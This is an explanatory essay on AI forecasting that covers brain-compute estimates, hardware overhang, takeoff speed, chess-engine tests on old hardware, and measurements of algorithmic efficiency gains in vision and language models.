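# Easy routes to greater intelligence, intelligence ceilings, and the timing of advanced AI

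## What would count as an easy route, and what would count as a ceiling

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought. Most current systems use machine learning, in which a program acquires its abilities by adjusting itself to large amounts of data. Older programs followed rules written by a programmer. Progress has come partly from more and better chips, which are expensive, and partly from better methods. Anyone forecasting how far and how fast AI will go has to ask whether researchers might find a much cheaper way to reach the same or greater abilities, and whether some hard limit would stop the systems first.

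The starting point is already high. In mid-September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had the top score (166) on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the model led on mathematics tests but not on software engineering.

### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually measure the resources an AI system needs in *compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running it. They count compute in FLOP (floating point operations). One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. FLOP counts the total number of operations, and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) is the rate at which a computer performs them. The numbers get long, so 1e15 stands for a 1 followed by 15 zeros. Each extra zero is one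 *order of magnitude*, a factor of ten.

*Training compute* is the computation developers use once to build a system, and *inference compute* is the computation they use each time it runs. Training compute can be vastly larger. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that recognises objects in photographs. Training it took about 1e19 FLOP and classifying one image takes about 1e10, so training took as much computation as classifying a billion images. Anyone with enough hardware to train a large system can therefore usually run a great many copies of it.

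*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute a method needs to reach a given level of capability. Suppose a laboratory uses 1e24 FLOP to train a model that scores 80% on a test. A year later, a rival gets the same score with a newer method and 1e23 FLOP, so the newer method is ten times as efficient. If the rival then uses 1e24 FLOP, the result should match what the old method would have needed 1e25 FLOP to produce. That 1e25 FLOP is the rival's *effective compute*, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

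*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the size of a gain, such as the 80% in this example, may depend on the test. One well-known measurement, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, tracked how much training compute later programs needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier, on a standard collection of photographs. A method that saves a lot of compute on photographs might save very little on legal drafting, so anyone claiming that algorithms have become so many times better needs to specify the task.

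### Two easy routes

An easy route, for present purposes, is one along which AI becomes much more capable without a matching rise in spending on chips.

The hardware needed for advanced AI might already exist. Data centres hold a huge stock of chips that their owners bought for other work or for weaker AI. If somebody wrote a program that could do a skilled person's job on those chips, the program's owners could start a great many copies almost at once, without building more hardware. Writers on AI call this a *hardware overhang*, though they disagree about exactly what the term covers.

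An *algorithmic shortcut* is an undiscovered method that would reach a given capability with orders of magnitude less compute than any known method. Discovering a large enough shortcut would immediately create an overhang, because the compute requirement would shrink while the stock of chips stayed the same. But chips can also accumulate for decades without anyone finding a shortcut.

A method can take little compute to run and still be very hard to find. Carlsmith says his main estimate holds "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) went further. He considered software the biggest bottleneck on the way to AI and thought nobody was then close to the right algorithms. On that view, extrapolating hardware growth is a poor way to predict progress toward AI, and the decisive step could be an idea, which is harder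 to foresee than the building of factories.

### Three ceilings

People who say that intelligence must have a ceiling may mean different limits, and evidence for one limit may not be evidence for another.

Physics sets a *ceiling on computation*. Chips use energy and give off heat, signals cannot travel faster than light, and the matter to build with is limited. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out endless growth, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near what physics allows. If he is right, this ceiling is far above the human level.

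Even with unlimited chips, there would be a *ceiling on what computation can work out*. Mathematicians have proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Other problems can be solved, but every known method takes a number of steps that grows very quickly with the size of the problem. Missing information can also limit what a computer can predict. Small errors in today's measurements of the atmosphere grow until the forecast is no longer useful, and a faster computer can't make up for measurements that weren't taken.

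Finally, there is a *ceiling on what being right can achieve*. A doctor who correctly diagnoses a disease cannot cure it if no treatment exists. Even if a machine picks the right drug on its first try, the drug still has to go through a trial, which takes as long as patients take to recover.

These are easy to confuse. Proving that no computer can predict the weather far ahead would not settle whether a machine can design a better machine. Physics may also allow chips a million times faster without the extra calculation being useful.

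### The brain as a yardstick

"Far cheaper" and "far beyond" both need a reference point, usually the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and is the only object that certainly has human-level intelligence. Earlier forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil asked when computers would match it. Ajeya Cotra's later and very influential forecast treats the brain as a "proof of concept" for general intelligence, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls such comparisons "intuitively compelling guesses", which is about right.

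Nobody can read a FLOP rating off a brain. Carlsmith, who did his study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. The one he trusts most counts signals. Neurons, the brain's main signalling cells, send electrical pulses called spikes to one another across junctions called synapses. Carlsmith reasons that whatever happens inside a cell can matter to a person's performance only if it changes the signals that the cell sends out. A model that gets the signals right could therefore leave out most of the chemistry. The count goes like this:

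| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second, whole brain | 1e13 | 1e15 |
| FLOP to model one spike through one synapse | 1 | 100 |
| **FLOP/s, whole brain** | **1e13** | **1e17** |

The firing rate is lower than in many older estimates, several of which assumed 10 or even 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith chose a lower rate mainly because of how much energy spikes take. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

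The number of FLOP per spike is more of a judgement call. The low end assumes that a spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount, which a computer can imitate with one addition. The high end allows for complications, such as a model that uses 40 FLOP to capture how a synapse's response changes over some milliseconds. A simulation must also work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of roughly 1e11 neurons, which again gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He thinks learning plausibly fits within that range too, but he is less sure about it.

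The range spans a factor of 10,000. In 2020 a V100, a chip that cost about $10,000, could perform up to 1e14 FLOP/s, so matching the brain's calculation would have taken somewhere between a tenth of one chip and a thousand chips. Carlsmith assumes that memory and the speed of moving data around are adequate, so these figures leave them out. He thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed.

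The true figure could lie outside the range. In his shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith lists reasons on both sides. One very detailed model of a single neuron's behaviour would imply about 1e21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Scaling up from the retina, whose function neuroscientists understand comparatively well, gives anything from 1e12 to 1e20, depending on how much one thinks the retina does. Reasons to expect a lower figure include that neurons are noisy and partly redundant, and that evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith finds the case for lower numbers stronger, but warns that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is necessary.

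Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), argues that 1e14 FLOP/s is more than enough. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which is vastly slower. Counting spikes gives an estimate of the compute needed to simulate the brain, but an engineer who understood the brain's method could just run the method. The argument is good, but the saving depends on someone first understanding the method, and Byrnes says he is stating its size, perhaps a factor of 100, without justification.

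Carlsmith says his figures are amounts of computation that would suffice and may be well above the minimum. He compares the problem to learning how to build a bridge from a single old one. You can count its bricks and learn that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a better engineer could manage with 20,000. His figures therefore leave open how much less computation than the brain a shortcut could use. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected very little room for savings on at least some tasks, because the brain already does them almost as efficiently as possible and uses most of its resources to do so.

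All of this concerns the compute needed to run a mind. The simplest way to estimate the compute needed to teach one is to multiply the brain's FLOP/s by the length of an upbringing, roughly thirty years or about 1e9 seconds. Cotra's central estimate for the brain in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is 1e15 FLOP/s, which gives 1e24 FLOP for learning up to adulthood. Carlsmith's full range would give 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP.

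Cotra multiplied 1e24 by a factor centred on 1,000, partly on the grounds that human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. In *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, Byrnes argues that this counts the same inefficiency twice, because the conversion from synapses to computer operations already allows for it.

AI training reached the lifetime figure some time ago. Epoch AI noted in 2022 that Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5e24 FLOP to train, and PaLM fell well short of what a thirty-year-old can do. If the estimate for the brain is roughly right, the brain got much more out of each operation than PaLM's training did. That might mean a large shortcut exists. Or the lifetime figure may leave out most of the computation required, because evolution has already shaped a baby's brain. Cotra estimates that all nervous systems since the first neurons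 have performed around 1e41 FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude more than the lifetime figure. Nobody knows how much of that computation an engineer would have to repeat.

### When, and how abruptly

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that AI would not stop at the human level. A machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself. That machine could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

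Good's argument seems less like science fiction now that developers hand part of their own research to AI systems, but it doesn't establish when advanced AI will arrive or how fast it will improve. Chalmers splits the argument into three steps. AI will reach human level "before long", surpass every human "soon after", and "soon after" that be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He allows "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A reader can accept his estimate of when AI will reach human level and reject his estimate of how quickly the later steps will follow, or the reverse.

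When advanced AI arrives is a separate question from how abruptly it goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a transition called *takeoff*. If the crucial program is found only after decades of chip-building, advanced AI will arrive late, but takeoff may be very sudden. If capability instead rises in step with spending on chips, human-level AI could come early and the rest could follow gradually.

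Ceilings matter especially for the second question. In a 1996 essay that he later marked obsolete, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined AI designers who need two years of work, as they experience it, to double the speed of computers. If the designers themselves run on those computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. Computers would then be infinitely fast, which is physically impossible. How many of the doublings could happen depends on how high the ceiling on computation is and on whether each doubling takes no more work than the last.

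## Hardware overhang: when the computers arrive before the program

Yudkowsky's imagined designers have to wait for each faster computer before they can work faster, but they wouldn't if the world had already built far more hardware than the first human-level program needs. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from an AI forecasting research group, defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody finishes the software. If the software comes first, running it is very expensive and powerful AI stays rare for a while.

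The effect of advanced AI depends heavily on how many copies the hardware can run. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, illustrates this with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. If each AGI needed so much compute that only a few could run, the world would at first look much the same. A hundred million AGIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would instead have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce.

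### Other meanings of "overhang"

People use "overhang" to mean several other things. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* describes an informal poll of the writer's friends, in which the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. That definition leaves out how many systems the hardware could run. The post suggests instead that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. A company that owns 100,000 chips and trains its best model on 10,000 of them has an overhang in this sense. This sense matters most in the argument over whether a pause in AI development would lead to a sudden jump later.

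Others use the word for the gap between the first AGI's algorithms and the best possible ones. The first AGI may be inefficient, as first versions of programs tend to be, and need a supercomputer to do what a well-designed program could do on a desktop. Its owners, or the AGI itself, could then get much more out of the same supercomputer by rewriting the program.

You On AI Encyclopedia's *Deployment Overhang* uses that phrase for the gap between what existing AI systems can do and what people and organisations have learned to do with them.

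| Term | What the world has plenty of | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang | Chips that could run powerful AI | The program |
| Room to scale up | Chips that could join the largest training run | A decision to use them for it |
| Algorithm gap | Savings available from better methods | Someone, or some AI, to find them |
| Deployment overhang | Ability in existing models | Users who put it to work |

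One of these can exist without the others. For example, if every copy of the first AGI needed a whole data centre to run, there would be no hardware overhang, but there might be an enormous algorithm gap.

### Early and soft, or late and sharp

The best-known argument about hardware overhang comes from Shulman and Sandberg's 2010 conference paper *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, whose title uses "singularity" for what Good called an intelligence explosion. The paper starts from an argument that several prominent AI researchers had made: computers more powerful than the human brain will be cheap within several decades, and people will probably write human-level software within two decades after that, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

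Critics usually attack the step from hardware to software, since having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing what program to run on it. Sandberg partly agrees in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his blog summary of the talk. He writes that better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often brought bigger improvements. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, yet machine intelligence had not grown nearly as much. Shulman and Sandberg suspected that the missing insights have to come one after another. Researchers can't build on an experiment until it has finished, and 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

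Their own argument works whichever side is right about the bottleneck:

1. Extra hardware makes an AI more effective, because its owners can run it faster, make it larger or run more copies.
2. If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers will create the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a machine that runs it. It will take up nearly all of that machine, and further progress will at first be only about as fast as the growth of hardware.
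3. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will go on improving long after it could have run a human-level mind. When somebody finally writes the program, its owners can run many copies, or much faster ones, right away.
4. So anyone who expects the software to be easy should expect AI to come early and take off gradually. Anyone who expects it to be hard should expect AI to come late and take off suddenly.

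Suppose the computing power that a given budget buys doubles every two years. If the program is ready in the year when the biggest affordable machine can just run it, its owners can run one copy, and two years later they can afford two. If the program is instead finished twenty years after that machine becomes affordable, computing power per dollar has doubled ten times, and the same budget pays for 1,024 copies on the first day. Salamon (2011) made a similar point about speed. A brain runs at a fixed rate, but an AI whose software arrived long after the necessary hardware might think far faster than a person from the start.

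Sandberg's claim that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth arrival seems too strong, because human-level AI could come late if it needs far more hardware than people expected. Carlsmith gives a less than 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 1e21 FLOP/s, a million times the amount he thinks is probably enough. In that case the program might be ready first but lack sufficient hardware until 2070, and the takeoff would be gradual. AI could also come early and suddenly, if somebody stumbled on the right program when existing chips were already more than enough. How sudden the takeoff is depends on whether the hardware or the software comes last, and on how long the other has been ready. This implies particular dates only if one also accepts that brain-level hardware gets cheap by about 2040.

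Step 3 also depends on the chip industry continuing to grow while AI disappoints. That was a fair assumption in 2010, because people bought chips for reasons other than AI. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips (GPUs) a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most went into gaming machines, but they were also suited to training language models, and the factories could easily switch to new designs. So there was an overhang, partly of chips and partly of factory capacity. The essay estimates that AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, which looks too high. At the 3.3-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimated earlier, capacity would have grown about 200-fold by the middle of 2026.

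Companies now design and buy the most useful chips specifically for AI. If AI stopped improving for ten years, few companies would keep buying them at the present rate. If a breakthrough came after that, fewer chips would be available than a simple extrapolation suggests.

### Copies after training

A bigger problem with step 2 is that training an AI takes far more compute than running it. A developer with barely enough hardware to train the first human-level AI can therefore run a huge number of copies afterwards, whereas step 2 assumes it can barely run one.

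The number is fairly easy to work out for a language model. Such a model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. Call the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N FLOP. During training the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about another 4N. If training lasts T seconds, then:

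- training takes 6ND FLOP in total
- the training cluster therefore performs 6ND/T FLOP/s
- running the finished model takes 2N FLOP per token
- the same cluster can therefore generate (6ND/T) ÷ 2N = 3D/T tokens per second.

The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model takes more compute to run, but its developer also needed a larger cluster to train it in the same time.

Suppose a model is trained on 1e13 tokens over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The same cluster can then generate about 3.5 million tokens per second. If each copy generates 10 tokens per second, which is faster than most people talk, the cluster can run about 350,000 copies. Training on twice as many tokens in the same time would double that number, and training on the same tokens over twice as long would halve it.

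This is too optimistic, mainly because of memory. During training, the chips process large batches of text in parallel. When a model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the chips must fetch the parameters from memory again for each token. Copies running side by side can share that work, but each needs its own record of what it has read so far, called the KV cache. The cache gets especially large for *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* describes caches outgrowing the fast memory on GPUs. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, more than 85% of agents' tokens come from stored text they are rereading.

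The memory problem also lowers *utilisation*, the share of a chip's peak speed that does useful work. The rate 6ND/T already allows for time wasted in training, but chips usually waste more when they generate text. If utilisation fell to a fifth of its training level, the 350,000 copies would become 70,000. The fifth is only illustrative, since the loss depends on the model, the chip and the length of the text. Even estimates that take memory into account can be too high. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes a check of Epoch AI's estimates on the Chinese model Kimi K3, in which Nvidia's recent GB300 chip delivered about half the predicted output.

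The answer also depends on what counts as one worker. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy around 100,000 digital workers, assuming that each needs as much compute as a brain, 1e15 FLOP/s. Its main estimate was about 500 times as high.

Still, even 35,000 copies are very different from one copy that fills the biggest machine. This weakens the case that an early arrival must mean a soft takeoff, though it doesn't show that takeoff would be sudden. The new copies would mostly replace old ones if last year's model was nearly as good and already had hundreds of thousands of copies at work, but they would be a new workforce if that model couldn't do the job at all.

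It also matters how much the extra copies help. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that more agents working in parallel can solve many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He admits that he has less experimental data than he would like, and he has to extrapolate a long way to reach a billion agents. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is a possible counterexample, since many people credit it to a large swarm of agents.

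In Shulman and Sandberg's late scenario, software takes a long time because insights come one after another and adding researchers doesn't help much. But then a hundred thousand copies of an AI researcher might not help much either, in which case the late takeoff would be less sharp than they suggest. Running the copies faster would avoid part of this problem, though they would still have to wait for experiments.

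### Modern chess programs on old computers

An overhang is useful only if the new program can run on existing chips. Chess is a good test of this because its programs go back to the 1950s and its players have ratings. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%.

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It had 30 processors running at 120 MHz and 480 chips built only for chess, and its algorithms were simple by today's standards. A forum user called hippke asked how small a computer could have done the same with a modern program.

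*Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020) used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, which don't use neural networks. Stockfish played 10,000 simulated matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs, which served to calibrate the ratings. To imitate a slower computer, hippke limited how many positions Stockfish could examine in each game. He then used old benchmarks to estimate the processor speed needed to examine that many positions in normal tournament time, and the approximate year in which such a processor came out.

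| Computer that the test imitated | Stockfish 8's rating |
|---|---|
| 2019 computer | about 3,400 |
| 1997 desktop (Pentium II, 300 MHz) | about 3,000 |
| 1994 desktop (486, 100 MHz) | about 2,850, Kasparov's level |

So an ordinary desktop from 1994 was fast enough to play at the world champion's level, three years before a supercomputer did. By hippke's estimate, the overhang at its widest was slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute. The compute estimates could be off by perhaps 20% and the dates by up to two years, but neither error would change the conclusion much.

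The gap is smaller on even older machines, because a very slow computer can't do much with any algorithm. hippke expected further improvements to Stockfish to bring diminishing returns on a 486 and guessed that the total saving would stay below three orders of magnitude.

Memory is a weak point of the experiment. Hippke reduced speed but kept memory constant, and acknowledged in a comment under the post that Stockfish had 1 gigabyte. A 486 could in principle have used that much, but almost nobody had it at the time. The result therefore shows that the processor was good enough, but it is less clear that the whole computer was.

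Chess programs that use neural networks, which learn from examples or practice games, did worse on old hardware. Leela Chess Zero reached a rating of about 3,000 on a simulated Pentium 200, but Stockfish needed about half as much compute to play equally well. Some old machines couldn't run the larger networks. This matters because today's leading AI systems are also neural networks.

*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposed a fuller test that would run old and new programs on both old and new hardware. The old program would be the version of Fritz that won the 1995 computer championship. If a modern program beat Fritz easily on a new computer but only narrowly on an old one, much of the apparent progress in algorithms would be adaptation to bigger machines, which does little to improve performance on existing chips.

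AI chips also become outdated quickly. Forkast reported a benchmark in which a system of 72 GB300 chips ran about 91,500 agents per megawatt, at 20 tokens per second each. That was roughly 20 times as many per megawatt as Nvidia's previous-generation H200. The H200 can still run agents, but an owner who is short of electricity has a strong reason to replace it. New software might also depend on a type of chip that hardly exists yet. As hippke points out, the overhang would then be small until factories had made more of that type, however many other chips were available.

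### Can ideas and compute be separated?

The 1994 desktop was fast enough, but people needed much better computers to create Stockfish. Its developers test proposed changes over thousands of games on volunteers' computers and keep the changes that win. Nobody could have done this on anything near that scale with the computers of 1994.

The same may be true of AI in general. Sandberg noted in 2010 that better hardware lets researchers use larger datasets and even evolve new algorithms automatically. If good ideas come mostly from big experiments, hardware and software are hardly separate bottlenecks. The software would arrive soon after the hardware needed to run the experiments, leaving too little time for a large overhang to build up.

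*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, considers a closely related objection. If AI systems took over AI research, their progress might accelerate without any new chips, but their experiments would still need compute, and a shortage of it could eventually hold them back. Forethought does not find the objection convincing and sees a good chance that compute becomes a serious limit only in the late stages of the acceleration. Chess is weak evidence for the objection, because improving a chess program by trial and error takes many games and little insight. A researcher with a really new idea might need far fewer experiments.

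### Which overhangs exist in late 2026

Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed in low-precision (8-bit) arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100 (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million.

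The stock of AI computing power is growing fast. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The data show some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI does not consider them statistically significant, and they may just reflect buyers being between two generations of chips.

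The capacity of AI chips to run agents has grown faster than their peak speed. Li (2026) found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that all the chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 had 2.6 times the total peak speed of those sold up to a year earlier, and 4.6 times the capacity to run agents. Li's measure of capacity, which he explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), also accounts for memory and communication between chips. It assumes an agent that has about 262,000 tokens in its cache and processes about 1,000 new ones per request.

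The newest chips account for most of the difference. According to the Russian report on Li's estimate, Nvidia's Blackwell generation provides about 73% of the capacity to run agents but only 50% of the peak speed. A GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, but Epoch AI expects the next step to increase capacity only about 2.2 times, so growth should slow.

Whether this is a hardware overhang depends on how much compute the first human-level program needs, which we can estimate roughly from the brain. An H100 performs about 1e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the amount Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain. If so, the chips running at the end of 2025 could have matched about 16 million brains. His full range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s gives from 1.6 billion down to 160,000 brains, before any deduction for memory.

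Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises another estimate by Li, this one based on real models. The AI chips shipped through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once using the most advanced models. Working without a break, these agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. With models that need less compute, the same chips could run almost 2 billion agents. So if somebody finished a program that could do any skilled job with no more compute than today's best models use, there would be a very large hardware overhang. If each copy needed a thousand times as much compute, the chips could run only 30,000 to 170,000 copies.

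The program doesn't fully exist yet. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether the leading models can automate AI research and development, and Stewart's short answer in October 2026 was "not yet". But models already do a good deal of other work, which keeps the chips busy. The June issue of *The Epoch Brief* reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply, and Epoch AI expected a shortage of compute soon, especially for agents that work with long texts. Users of a much better program could outbid users of the existing ones for chips. The world would then lose the work the old programs had been doing, so the net gain would be smaller than the number of new copies suggests.

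Developers have some room to scale up. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, though companies may have done larger ones without publishing the figure. A company with a million H100-equivalents running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed could perform about 3.5e27 FLOP in 100 days, or seven times as much. The largest runs have grown roughly fivefold a year, so this is little more than one year's growth. All 16 million H100-equivalents would allow a run about 110 times the size of Grok 4's, but they are spread across many locations and owners, so nobody could easily combine them.

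There is almost certainly an algorithm gap as well. Stewart cites a study by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, who found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years. Cheaper chips explain some of this, but with costs falling this fast, it would be surprising if today's algorithms were already the best possible. The trend doesn't show how much further costs can fall.

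The deployment overhang is easier to see. Tom's Hardware cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40% of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier but still a minority. As Stewart says, it is an open question whether anyone will want tens of millions of agents.

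## How much better algorithms have already saved

The 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of AI performance that Stewart cites reflects both cheaper chips and better methods. We need to separate the two to judge whether somebody might find an algorithmic shortcut. We also need to know whether past savings came from many small improvements or a few large ones.

### Same score, less compute

To measure gains in algorithmic efficiency, researchers fix a level of performance and compare the least compute needed to reach it in different years. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, as their target. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of test photographs. They retrained later classifiers, mostly from public code, and calculated the compute each needed to match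 AlexNet's accuracy by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them. By 2019 the best classifier, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes and used half as many FLOP in each. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Over the same period, chips would have improved about 11-fold under Moore's law, which traditionally meant a doubling every two years.

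The result depends on some fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet took 90 passes to train but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62, and counting only those 62 would cut the gain to 30-fold. The choice of target matters even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy (on a stricter test that allows one guess) halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every three weeks. The first model to set a record probably uses more compute than it needs, which leaves more for later models to save.

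### The threefold figure for language models

Language models are harder to compare, because developers rarely train a new model just to match an old one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, therefore fitted a formula to about 230 models. For each model they took its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, on standard collections of text. They started from a known relation between loss and scale:

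L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as before. E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that each year of better methods multiplies the effective values of N and D by fixed factors, so that a newer model performs like an older one that is larger and was trained on more text. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so effective compute grows by the product of the two factors. For example, if effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

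The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), so it fell nearly threefold each year. If that trend held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so added compute contributed more than better algorithms did.

Other estimates seem to agree. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and an estimate of threefold a year from the falling prices of open models. But neither measures the same thing as training loss, so the agreement may be partly luck.

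Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000-fold figure. They did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. They also warned that some methods might help large models more than small ones, but their main formula applies the same multiplier to all models from the same year.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out another problem. The formula has to separate the effect of larger datasets on loss from the effect of better methods, but laboratories choose the size of their datasets partly according to how good their methods are. Whitfill compares two estimates of β, which determines how quickly loss falls as data grows. Experiments that keep the method fixed give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. If the fit underestimates the effect of data, it attributes too much of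 the improvement to the passage of time. Whitfill's preliminary estimate is that this overstates the rate of progress by a factor of about nine.

That correction can't be right as it stands, because dividing the whole exponential growth rate by nine would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to threefold, less than later experiments measured directly. Whitfill says that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. The bias can also go the other way. A laboratory with good methods may need less data, which makes progress look too fast, but it may also be the best at collecting data, which makes progress look too slow. In one of Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second. He suggests running experiments to address the bias.

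### Taking the improvements out again

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain.

The first experiments were *ablations*, which remove one improvement from a modern model and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. They covered common choices of recent years, such as the optimiser (the rule by which training adjusts the parameters) and the way the model represents word order. Most of these choices reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

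The largest change was in the network's architecture, or basic layout. Before 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, and the best-known kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A *transformer*, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, instead lets the calculation for each token draw directly on all earlier tokens.

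Together, the move to the transformer and the later refinements cut the compute needed for small models by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7, so the gains partly overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other studies: about twofold for running only part of the network on each token, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76-fold, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

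They suspected that the missing gain appears only in larger models. To test this, they trained LSTMs, modern transformers and 2017-style transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and tuned each type separately. Above a floor of 1.9, the loss of each type fell with training compute C according to

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α, which measures how quickly a model improves with compute, was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the 2017 version and 0.067 for the LSTM. Nearly a decade of refinements to the transformer hardly changed α, but moving from the LSTM to the transformer raised it a lot.

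The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because their scaling exponents differ slightly. To match a transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or roughly C^1.39, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. At the compute typical of notable models in 2017, the curves imply a 77-fold advantage.

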